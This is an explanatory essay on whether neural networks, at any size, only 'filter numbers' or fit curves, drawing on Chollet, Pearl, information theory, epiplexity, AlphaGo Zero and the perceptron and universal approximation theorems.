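# Whether neural networks can do more than filter numbers, whatever their size

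## What the claim says and how a neural network computes

An artificial neural network is a computer program that takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in several rounds, and outputs another list of numbers. Such programs recognise faces, translate between languages and write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because the operations are simple, some people conclude that a network can only filter numbers or fit a curve to them, and that making it bigger doesn't change this. The conclusion matters because developers have relied for years on making networks larger. Whether these people are right depends on exactly what they mean, which is hard to judge without knowing what a network does.

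### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 or 1. The output should be 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Three lines of arithmetic compute it:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero. The values h1 and h2 form a hidden layer, and y is the output layer. The example comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Only four inputs are possible, so one can run them all:

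| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The ReLU makes a difference only in the first row, where it turns −1 into 0. Without it, the three lines would reduce to y = 2 − (x1 + x2), and the outputs would be 2, 1, 1 and 0. Any number of layers that only multiply and add can likewise be replaced by a single such layer, so practical networks put a nonlinearity, such as the ReLU, between their layers.

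A single threshold unit, the simplest network, cannot compute XOR. It computes the sum w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, where w1, w2 and b are adjustable numbers, and outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. Suppose some choice of w1, w2 and b made the unit compute XOR.

For (0,1) and (1,0) both sums must be at least zero, so adding them gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≥ 0.

For (0,0) and (1,1) both sums must be negative, so adding them gives w1 + w2 + 2b < 0.

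No numbers satisfy both lines. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a similar proof and a geometric one. If the four inputs are the corners of a square, a threshold unit draws a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. But the two inputs that need a 1 are at opposite corners, and so are the two that need a 0. The diagonals joining each pair cross, so no straight line can separate the pairs. A single unit can compute all sixteen functions of two binary inputs except XOR and its opposite. The hidden layer solves the problem by sending (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, after which a straight line can separate the 1s from the 0s.

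A network's weights, or parameters, are its adjustable numbers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of values in each layer. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe such networks as function approximation machines, meaning that their weights can be tuned until they come close to a desired mapping from inputs to outputs.

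### How training finds the weights

The textbook's XOR network has weights chosen by hand. Nobody could do that for a network with billions of weights, so a procedure called gradient descent sets them instead. It starts from random weights, runs examples through the network and measures how far each output is from its target. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

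Suppose the last weight in the XOR network were −1 instead of −2. For the inputs 1 and 1, y would be 2 − 1 = 1, but the target is 0. The squared error is 1, and its rate of change with respect to that weight is 2 × 1 × h2 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight by 0.2, to −1.2, and the output drops to 0.8. Each further step on this example removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the weight approaches −2.

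With many layers, gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the best weights. *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that this is because of the nonlinearity, and that the result depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent would seldom find a solution to XOR as tidy as the one above. The examples also specify only what the network should output. Training determines what the hidden layers compute along the way, and someone has to examine the trained network to find out what that is.

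### From small networks to language models

A language model applies the same method to text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network then computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the first and longest stage of training, gradient descent raises the probability of the token that actually came next, over an amount of text comparable to the public web. To generate text, the model selects a probable token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass on the result.

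Most of today's language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text can use information from other positions. At each layer, the network calculates how much every position should take from each earlier one and adds up the contributions in those proportions. The proportions depend on the text, so the same weights can connect a pronoun to one noun in one sentence and to a different noun in the next.

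A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Chain of thought loosens this restriction by having the model write out intermediate text, such as the steps of a calculation. That text becomes part of the input for later passes, so the model can use thousands of passes on one problem.

Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable, so nobody needs to supply a worked solution for the model to copy. This complicates the description of a network as "fitting its examples", since the network itself generated many of the texts it trains on.

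### What a filter is

In signal processing, a filter lets part of a signal through and suppresses the rest. A filter in a heart monitor, for instance, removes mains hum from the trace of the heartbeat. The most common type of filter is linear, which means that each output is a weighted sum of inputs. *Linear filters* gives the moving average as an example: y[k] = ⅓x[k] + ⅓x[k−1] + ⅓x[k−2], where x[k] is the latest sample and the other two are the ones before it. A linear filter's response to the sum of two signals is always the sum of its responses to each. The XOR network is not a filter in this narrow sense, because it outputs 1 for (1,0) and 1 for (0,1), but 0 for their sum, (1,1).

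Engineers also use "filter" in a wider sense. A running median, which replaces each sample with the middle value of the last three, is a nonlinear filter. Adaptive filters adjust their own coefficients to reduce an error signal, much as gradient descent does, and many authors class neural networks as nonlinear filters. In image recognition, "filter" is the usual name for a small block of weights that a network slides across a picture. Calling a network a filter in this wide sense is correct but gives little information about what the network can do.

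People who complain informally that neural networks "only filter numbers" usually mean something stronger, that the output contains nothing that wasn't already in the input or the training data, and that the network merely passes this material on, thins it out or blends it. People who call training "curve fitting" mean something related, that training draws a smooth curve through the examples and the network's answers are points on that curve. Neither phrase is precise enough to test as it stands.

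### Chollet's argument

In May 2017, François Chollet published a much more careful version of the claim in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras Blog. Chollet created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks. Deep learning means using networks with many layers.

Chollet describes a network geometrically. A list of numbers is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so a network's inputs and outputs are points. Each layer moves the points in a simple way, and together the layers make one very complicated movement. Chollet compares this to smoothing out a crumpled ball of paper, one small gesture at a time. Gradient descent requires the movement to be differentiable, which means the output must change at a definite rate when a weight changes. Chollet infers that the whole transformation from input to output has to be smooth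 and continuous, and regards this as a significant constraint.

A network can map one cloud of points onto another if a learnable continuous transformation connects them and the training examples sample it densely. Chollet argues that most programs one might want don't meet these conditions. Either no network of practical size can represent the program, or one can but training won't find it, because the transformation is too complex or the right data are missing. Adding layers and data can therefore "only superficially palliate" some of these problems. In 2017 Chollet wrote that programming, long-term planning and applying the scientific method were out of reach, however much data was available. One example was writing software from a product manager's description, which AI systems now do routinely.

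Behind this lies a distinction between two ways of coping with the new. Local generalisation, in Chollet's terms, covers situations very close to past data. Extreme generalisation means adapting to radically new ones with little data or none. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few attempts. (The comparison leaves out the centuries of observation and experiment that went into the physics, so it flatters the human side somewhat.)

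Continuity alone does not rule out exact logic on a finite set of inputs, so it is weak evidence that a network cannot run most programs. The XOR network is continuous everywhere and gives the exact answer for all four of its valid inputs. Chollet accepts in *Deep Learning with Python* that one can to some extent embed a discrete program in a continuous surface, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. The claim therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions, practical size and learnability, for which the 2017 essay offers examples but no proof.

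*Deep Learning with Python, Third Edition* (Watson and Chollet, 2025) keeps the argument almost word for word. It still describes a network as a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations, and it compares a trained language model to a database that one can only retrieve from, with blending between neighbouring entries. It is firmer about scale than in 2017, stating that more layers and more data "won't solve the fundamental problems". As evidence it cites ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed so that each follows a rule the solver has not met before. Between 2019 and 2025 the basic language models grew about 50,000-fold, while their score on the first version of the puzzles rose from 0% to around 10%. Watson and Chollet expect an ordinary reader to score above 95%.

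The same chapter, however, reports a change that narrows the claim considerably. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that works through many reasoning steps before it answers. It scored 76% on these puzzles at about $200 per task, and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. Chollet saw in this the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, by which he means the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems on the spot, though he objected to the cost and noted that o3 still failed many tasks that people find easy. So in 2025 the claim is about a network with frozen weights that retrieves what it has stored. It doesn't cover a system that uses such a network in a search or keeps adjusting its weights during the test. When a third version of the puzzles came out in March 2026, Chollet said in Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that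 models hold more knowledge than a person but have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time".

### Pearl and Darwiche

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for work on reasoning with probabilities, did much to popularise the phrase "curve fitting". In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that all the achievements of deep learning amount to fitting a curve to data, and that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He objected that associations in data are not enough to answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened. He withdrew part of this objection in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, where he said that the restriction no longer holds when the data are text,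 because text can contain causal knowledge that people have written down. He still maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own.

The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche described deep learning as fitting functions to data, without explicit models of the world or reasoning about them. He also pointed out that every behaviour, intelligent or not, corresponds to some function from inputs to outputs. The open questions are then whether the function for a given task is compact enough for a network to represent and whether there are enough data to find it.

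### Four claims under one name

Chollet, Pearl and Darwiche do not all make the same claim, and the informal version mixes at least four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

The description claim is that a network's operation consists of arithmetic on numbers. One can check it by reading the code that runs the network and looking for anything else. People usually make this claim to infer a limit on what networks can do, which requires the further premise that nothing made of arithmetic could do the thing in question. A single arithmetical system that does it, whether a network or an ordinary program, would refute that premise.

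The representation claim is that no network, however large, can express certain functions or procedures. The evidence for it is mathematical proof. The two lines about the threshold unit are a small example of such a proof, since they hold for every possible choice of weights. But they cover only a single unit and fail once a hidden layer is added. A proof of this sort applies only to the class of networks it describes, so it matters a great deal whether that class allows one forward pass or many. Against the claim, one working construction shows that a network can express a particular function, and universal approximation theorems show the same for very broad families of functions, if the network can be as large as necessary. Chollet's version is limited to networks of practical size, which makes it weaker than the representation claim and harder to refute.

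Even if a suitable network exists, training might fail to find it. The learning claim holds that, whatever a network could express, training on data teaches it only to interpolate, that is, to answer for inputs that lie between examples it has seen, and not to extrapolate to inputs outside them. If the claim is true, a network trained on sums should do well on common numbers and badly on rare or longer ones, even though it could express a correct method for adding. Watson and Chollet report a pattern of this kind for language models that add without a calculator. Success on inputs demonstrably outside the training range would count against the claim, as would finding that a trained network contains a general procedure nobody put there. Such inputs are hard to identify, because hardly anyone can say what a model trained on much of the web has seen, and it is not obvious what lying "between"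 two examples means in a space of thousands of dimensions. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers control all the training data.

The last claim, saturation, is that capability levels off at a ceiling as size, data and compute (the amount of calculation) grow. It is independent of the learning claim. A network that only interpolates could keep improving for a long time, because more examples leave smaller gaps to fill, and one that learns general methods could still stall if useful data ran out. Evidence for saturation would be curves that flatten well short of the best possible score, on many tests, while the inputs keep growing. A curve that flattens near 100% shows only that the test has become too easy. Steady improvement would be evidence against the claim, at least over the range measured so far. The claim also needs to specify which inputs are growing.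 On the ARC-AGI puzzles, six years of larger models added about ten points, and then a model that used far more computation on each answer added more than sixty. These results show a plateau followed by a new method if only network size and training data are counted, but there may be no plateau if the computation used for answering is counted too.

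## Arguments from what a network is made of

The description claim, that a network's operation consists of arithmetic, is true. What people dispute is whether it implies a limit on what networks can do. Written out in full, the usual reasoning goes like this:

1. Every operation in a neural network is arithmetic on numbers.
2. A network consists of such operations and nothing else.
3. Whatever is true of every part of a thing is true of the whole thing.
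4. So a network as a whole only does arithmetic on numbers.
5. Nothing that only does arithmetic on numbers can reason, plan or discover anything.
6. So no network, however large, can reason, plan or discover anything.

### From parts to whole

Some properties of parts carry over to the whole, but others depend on how the parts are arranged. If every brick in a wall has mass, the wall has mass too, and adding bricks only gives it more. People who expect nothing new from larger networks seem to be thinking of properties like mass. But a program that sorts a list of names consists of instructions that each compare two items or move an item in memory. No single instruction sorts the list, and the program sorts it because of the order in which the instructions run. In neural networks, no single threshold unit can compute XOR, but a few of them wired together can.

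Some properties of a network's layers carry over to the whole network. If every layer is linear, so is the network, which is why practical networks need nonlinearities. Continuity, the basis of Chollet's argument, carries over too. Both results can be proved. Nobody has proved that the inability to plan carries over in the same way, and the sorting program shows that one can't simply assume it does.

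The word "only" makes the gap hard to notice. If line 4 means that every step is an arithmetical step, it is true and follows from the first two lines, but line 5 is then a separate premise that needs its own evidence. If line 4 means that arithmetic is the only true description of what the network does, line 5 becomes trivial, but line 4 assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns against building superhuman AI, makes a similar point with digital photographs. Its page *Aren't AIs "just math"?* says that ones and zeros can encode a picture of flowers, and that it would be a fallacy of composition to conclude that the picture must be about numbers. The forum post *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* adds that "multiplying matrices" is already a high-level description. A matrix is a grid of numbers,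 and computers carry out a layer's arithmetic by multiplying matrices. Physically, a chip changes voltages, and it multiplies matrices only under a convention about which voltages stand for which numbers. Someone who accepts that description can't reject "it is translating a sentence" merely because it is higher-level.

A commenter on that post raised a good objection. People once expected that any machine able to play chess would need general strategic skill, but programmers built chess programs with algorithms that were useless for anything else. Saying that such a machine was "just executing a chess algorithm" was therefore informative, because it implied that the machine would fail outside chess. Saying that a network is "just" doing something can likewise imply a real prediction. But the evidence in the chess case came from how the programs worked and what they could not do, not from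 the fact that they consisted of arithmetic, which would also have been true of a program with general strategic skill.

### The same argument applied to brains

A neuron receives chemical signals from other neurons and fires an electrical pulse when their combined effect is strong enough. Described one at a time, neurons only pass signals. Replacing "arithmetic on numbers" with "passing signals" in the six lines above leads to the conclusion that no human can reason or plan. People do both, so this pattern of reasoning is unreliable for both brains and networks.

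This parity argument shows that a whole can reason even if its parts cannot, but it provides no evidence that any network does plan. A heap of sand is also made of parts that cannot reason, and the heap cannot reason either. A critic can therefore accept the argument and look for some other difference between brains and networks. Joar Skalse, an AI researcher, gives the best reply of this kind in the forum post *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* and the discussion under it.

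When GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT were the usual examples of language models, Skalse collected arguments against the view that making these models bigger would be enough to reach human-level AI. The collection was deliberately one-sided, and Skalse was very uncertain whether the view was right.

One argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thoughts have parts that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. He used this to explain why anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one, and why people understand "there are no elephants on Jupiter" without having met the idea before. A related argument is that programs use variables, so a rule written for x covers every value of x, whereas most networks are more like fixed circuits. If networks lack such structured representations, they should run into a limit at some point.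 Skalse noted that transformers might be partly an exception.

A commenter replied with the parity argument, which applies the same objections to brains. Neither multiplying matrices nor firing synapses looks much like combining symbols, and a finite brain is as much a fixed circuit as a network is. The commenter's rule was to ignore any argument that would imply something false about people.

Skalse answered that finite size does not settle the question. An ordinary computer is also finite, yet it is better to think of it as a machine that can run any program, because of how its parts are connected. So one has to ask what determines the connections. In a network, the architecture and training algorithm determine them, and both are known. Nobody knows what determines them in the brain, but it is probably not gradient descent. Skalse conceded that matrix multiplication can carry out discrete,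 symbol-like operations, and doubted only that gradient descent would produce them.

Skalse's clearest example is a fully connected network, in which every value in one layer feeds every value in the next, trained to output the same binary number it receives. If all the training examples are odd, it will not reliably copy even numbers. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the network computes the last digit of its output as w·x + b, where x is the last digit of the input and both w and b start at 0. Odd numbers end in 1 in binary, so x and the target are always 1 during training. Gradient descent therefore raises w and b by equal amounts until they add up to 1, which leaves each at ½. For an even number x is 0, so the output is ½ when it should be 0. The weights w = 1 and b = 0 fit the training examples equally well and would have copied the last digit of every number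 correctly, but training did not find them.

This reply does weaken the analogy with brains, because the fact that brains can reason doesn't show that gradient descent will produce a network that can. But it is no longer an argument from components, since it depends on training rather than on the arithmetic. It is a version of the learning claim, and only the results of training can support or refute it.

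The training rule, gradient descent, fits on one line, but nobody can work out from it what a network with billions of weights will compute. The commenter suggested that human text might be so hard to predict that training on it forces a network to develop structured representations. In the copying example, adding even numbers to the training set does this by pushing b to 0 and w to 1. Skalse worried that structured representations lose their advantage if a network can acquire them only from examples of every case. That worry is fair, but how many examples a network needs is an empirical question, and researchers have since found general algorithms inside some trained networks.

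### Whether a function can add information

The strongest form of the "filter" complaint applies whatever a network is made of. A trained network's output is a function of its input and its weights, and the weights depend on the training data, so it seems that nothing can come out that was not already in the input or the training data, and a theorem supports this.

Take three uncertain quantities X, Y and Z, where Z depends on X only through Y. The usual notation is X→Y→Z. The data processing inequality then states:

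I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose X is the suit of a card drawn from a shuffled pack, which has 2 bits of uncertainty. Y is the card's colour, which gives 1 bit about the suit, and Z is anything calculated from the colour. Hearts and diamonds can't be distinguished by colour alone, and neither can clubs and spades, so Z gives at most 1 bit about the suit.

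Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. One can split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The bar means "given", so I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. This is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

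For a network, X is whatever the task is about, Y is the training data and Z is the trained weights. Training cannot give the weights more information about X than the data contain. Li and colleagues point out that random choices during training don't help, because they are unrelated to X. A larger network doesn't help either. If a set of medical records leaves out the patients' blood types, and nothing else in the records is related to blood type, then no network of any size can recover the blood types. The same limit applies to a doctor who reads those records.

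Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use the inequality in a current version of the argument. They argue that training a model to reproduce its own outputs gives it no direction in which to improve, and that AI systems cannot improve themselves indefinitely unless they build explicit models, such as programs or equations, and test them. But they treat the inequality as an upper limit on the information available, and accept that different methods with limited resources can extract different parts of that information. They also accept that a neural network could build and test the explicit models.

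It can matter a great deal how far below the ceiling a learner starts. The number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of two primes. The number determines those primes, so in the theorem's sense, working them out adds no information, yet hardly anyone could name them. They are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, which the mathematician Frank Cole presented in 1903 after a long search by hand. Checking his answer takes one multiplication. For a product of two well-chosen primes with about 300 digits each, no publicly known method finds the factors in a practical time on ordinary computers, and much of today's encryption relies on that difficulty.

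A machine that could factor very large numbers would be a pure function of its input and would obey the data processing inequality, yet it would be extremely useful. So the premise that a function adds no information is correct, but it doesn't follow that the output is no more useful than the input. That would be true only for someone with unlimited computing power, who could easily compute the output themselves.

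### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Several researchers have tried to define a kind of information that takes the cost of computation into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a limited class of predictors, V. The usable information in X about Y is the amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty of the best predictor in V:

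I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V is the uncertainty left for the predictor. Computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example that decrypting a text increases its usable information.

Usable information measures how well a predictor can do. It doesn't measure how much structure the predictor had to learn to do that well. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate samples, within a time limit T. For each program P they add up two lengths in bits:

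|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once one has the program's predictions. If P* is the program that makes the total smallest, its length, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, and the other term is the time-bounded entropy. A long series of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best description comes from a tiny program that gives heads and tails equal odds. The pattern 010101… has little of either. Data have high epiplexity if describing them well within the time limit takes a long program, so there is a lot to learn from them.

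On these definitions, deterministic computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no efficient test can tell from random. The string has only k bits of ordinary entropy, but nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy for an observer limited to efficient methods. However, the generator adds only apparent randomness, from which there is nothing to learn. The theorems about structure are much weaker. They guarantee data whose epiplexity grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the data's length, and even this depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

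The evidence about structure is therefore mainly experimental. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran a rule for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they improved slowly as training continued, and the measured epiplexity was high. The programs for the three rules are almost identical and need the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced a lot of learnable structure.

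Further training on rule 54 showed how much the results depend on the computing budget. Models that had to output the final row directly seemed to learn more and more rules of thumb about the moving patterns. Other models, which could write out intermediate rows, suddenly did better above a certain amount of compute, probably because they had found the short solution of applying the rule repeatedly. Their measured epiplexity also dropped sharply.

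Another experiment bears on the idea that a network can only pass on what went into its data. A program generated sequences of eight symbols, drawing each symbol from a table of probabilities. Each network received only part of the table, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols so far. The generating program never did this, because it had the whole table. The networks learned to use the visible part first and later to estimate the rest, and their final error matched the theoretical value for doing both.

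The order of the data also mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games that gave either the moves first or the final position first. It is easy to work out the position from the moves but hard to work out the moves from the position. Models trained with the position first had a higher prediction error and higher measured epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, they did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This suggests that they had learned more about positions, although two tasks in one game are limited evidence for a general conclusion.

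Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. It is also hard to measure, because nobody can search all programs. They search only among neural networks, so they could miss a shorter program of another kind. Their quick estimate adds up how far the prediction error was above its final level during training, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and typically gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets alike. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and could be used to train a network directly. The work on epiplexity therefore answers the claim that computation can never produce anything new to learn, but it can't be used to predict how capable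 a particular network will become.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known case of a network gaining skill without human examples is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. An earlier program, AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, had trained partly on human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

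Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first the weights are random, and so is the play. Before each move, a search program uses the network's outputs to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search usually produces better move probabilities than the network did alone. When the game is over, the rules determine the winner. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

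After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while its opponent used 48. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had used human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

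Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often. It trained without human games, so it can't have got these sequences by blending them. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a post for general readers, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program was strong because it was no longer limited by human knowledge.

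The ratings partly support the objection that the system's strength came from its search, with the network only assisting. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the full system scored 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move after one forward pass, scored 3,055. The search added more than 2,000 points in play, and training had depended on it as well. This fits the later position of Watson and Chollet, whose claim doesn't cover networks that work inside a search. But the network's score without search was close to the 3,144 of the 2015 program that beat the European champion using search, so training had stored much of what the search found in the network's weights.

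AlphaGo Zero did need a signal from outside the network, the rules of Go. They let the program list every legal move, work out the position after any move, and score a finished game exactly. Its designers also built in the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The rules determine the best move in every position, so in the sense of the data processing inequality, they already contained all the information about good play. Turning that information into skill still took computation, including the 29 million games, much as finding a number's prime factors takes computation even though the number determines them.

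What would happen without such a signal? Li and colleagues extend the inequality to cover training with an outside signal S as well as data D:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The added term is the information about the task that the signal provides beyond what the data already contain. If a model trains only on its own outputs and nothing outside it checks them, that term is zero, and repeated training can at best preserve the information the model already has. Li and colleagues saw a case of this when they trained a model to judge whether answers met a set of requirements. The model had to guess the requirements and then learn from its own earlier verdicts. Over successive rounds, it accepted fewer and fewer of the same answers, until it rejected nearly all of them.

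In Go, the rules prevent this kind of drift because a lost game counts as a loss whatever the network estimated. Proof checkers do the same in mathematics, as do automatic tests in programming, though how much language models gain from training against them is a separate question. Essays and business plans are harder to judge because no program can score them as reliably as the rules score a game of Go.

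## Proofs about which functions a network can represent and learn

For many kinds of network, there are proofs that settle which functions they can compute, which can't be determined just from what a network is made of. Two of these proofs support the critics' view, because they concern networks that gain nothing from being larger.

### Networks that gain nothing from size

One case is the network without nonlinearities. If x is its input, and W1 and W2 are the weight matrices of its first two layers, then

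W2(W1x) = (W2W1)x = Wx

so one layer with the weights W = W2W1 does the work of both. A hundred such layers with 1,000 values each have 100 million weights between them, yet a single layer with one million weights computes the same function. Apart from any constants it adds, such a network is a linear filter in the engineer's narrow sense, and it remains one at every size.

The other case is the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) analyses an abstract version of it. Each first-layer unit looks at some of the points of a black-and-white picture and outputs 1 or 0 by any rule. An output unit multiplies these outputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and accepts the picture if the total exceeds a threshold. Without further restrictions, such a machine could compute any yes-or-no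 function of the picture, because a single first-layer unit could look at every point and compute the answer itself. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how many points each unit may look at, and called the largest number that any unit looks at the order of the perceptron.

Their best-known theorem is about parity, which is whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. To compute parity for a picture of n points, a perceptron needs at least one unit that takes input from all n. If every unit takes input from at most 99 points of a 100-point picture, the perceptron cannot compute parity, however many units it has.

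To see why a perceptron needs order at least n to compute the parity of n points, suppose one of order k can do it, and write 1 for a black point and 0 for a white one. Any rule about k points can be written as a weighted sum of products of at most k of them (XOR, for instance, is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2), so the perceptron's total is also such a sum. Parity stays the same when points swap places, so the total averaged over all rearrangements still exceeds the threshold for every odd picture and for no even one. This average depends only on t, the number of black points, and is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. As t goes from 0 to n, the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k is at least n.

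A second theorem concerns connectedness, meaning whether all the black parts of a picture are joined, when each unit receives input from only a small patch. Minsky and Papert take a long, disconnected figure that becomes connected when either end is altered, but not when both are. Altering either end alone must raise the total above the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so the two increases add, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both ends altered as connected. The same contradiction prevents a single threshold unit from computing XOR. Limiting the number of points each unit receives, instead of the distance between them, doesn't help much. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap around, some units would each need input from many hundreds of points.

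Both proofs assume that each first-layer unit receives only some of the points and that only a weighted sum follows that layer. Dropping either restriction makes parity easy to compute. If hidden units can receive all n points, and unit Tj outputs 1 when at least j of them are black, then T1 − T2 + T3 − … is 1 when the number of black points is odd and 0 when it is even. This takes only n threshold units. If the first layer stays restricted, adding layers also works. Thirty-one copies of the small XOR network, arranged in five rounds like a knockout tournament, compute the parity of 32 inputs, and no unit receives more than two numbers.

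Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorems about networks with many layers. Their intuition was that extending the work to such networks would be "sterile", and in a 1971 report to funders they wrote that they believed a perceptron with a hidden layer of threshold units could do little more than a low-order perceptron. This is wrong for parity, which a perceptron with such a layer can compute as the sum T1 − T2 + …. Papert (1988) later wrote that the book had shown serious limitations of one-layer perceptrons but had been misleading in what it suggested about other networks. He compared its reception to the story of Snow White, in which a pig's heart is mistaken for proof that the princess is dead.

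Minsky conceded less. In a recorded interview he complained that his colleagues believed a false rumour that the problem had gone away, when it remained for networks with many layers but no loops. He had a point about networks in which each unit receives at most k numbers. After L layers, the output can depend on at most k^L inputs, so larger pictures need more layers. This doesn't limit networks that can add layers as the task grows.

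### The universal approximation theorem

For a single hidden layer whose units see the whole input, the general result goes against the critics. Such a network computes

F(x) = a1·σ(w1·x + b1) + … + am·σ(wm·x + bm)

where σ is the nonlinearity, m is the number of hidden units and the other letters apart from x are weights. Take any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then there are a number m and a choice of weights such that F(x) differs from f(x) by at most ε for every x in that range.

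George Cybenko proved this in 1989 for continuous S-shaped nonlinearities, which level off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar theorem the same year, as did Ken-ichi Funahashi. Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that a continuous σ works if and only if it is not a polynomial, as Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) recount in their survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*.

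The exception is a third case in which size doesn't help. If σ(z) = z², every network of this form computes a polynomial of degree at most 2. Such a network can compute XOR, as (x1 − x2)², but when it approximates x³ between 0 and 1, its error is at least 1/32 somewhere, however many units it has. The exception doesn't cover the ReLU, which is not a polynomial because it bends at zero.

The network size in the theorem can depend on the function and the tolerance, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one size is enough for every function.

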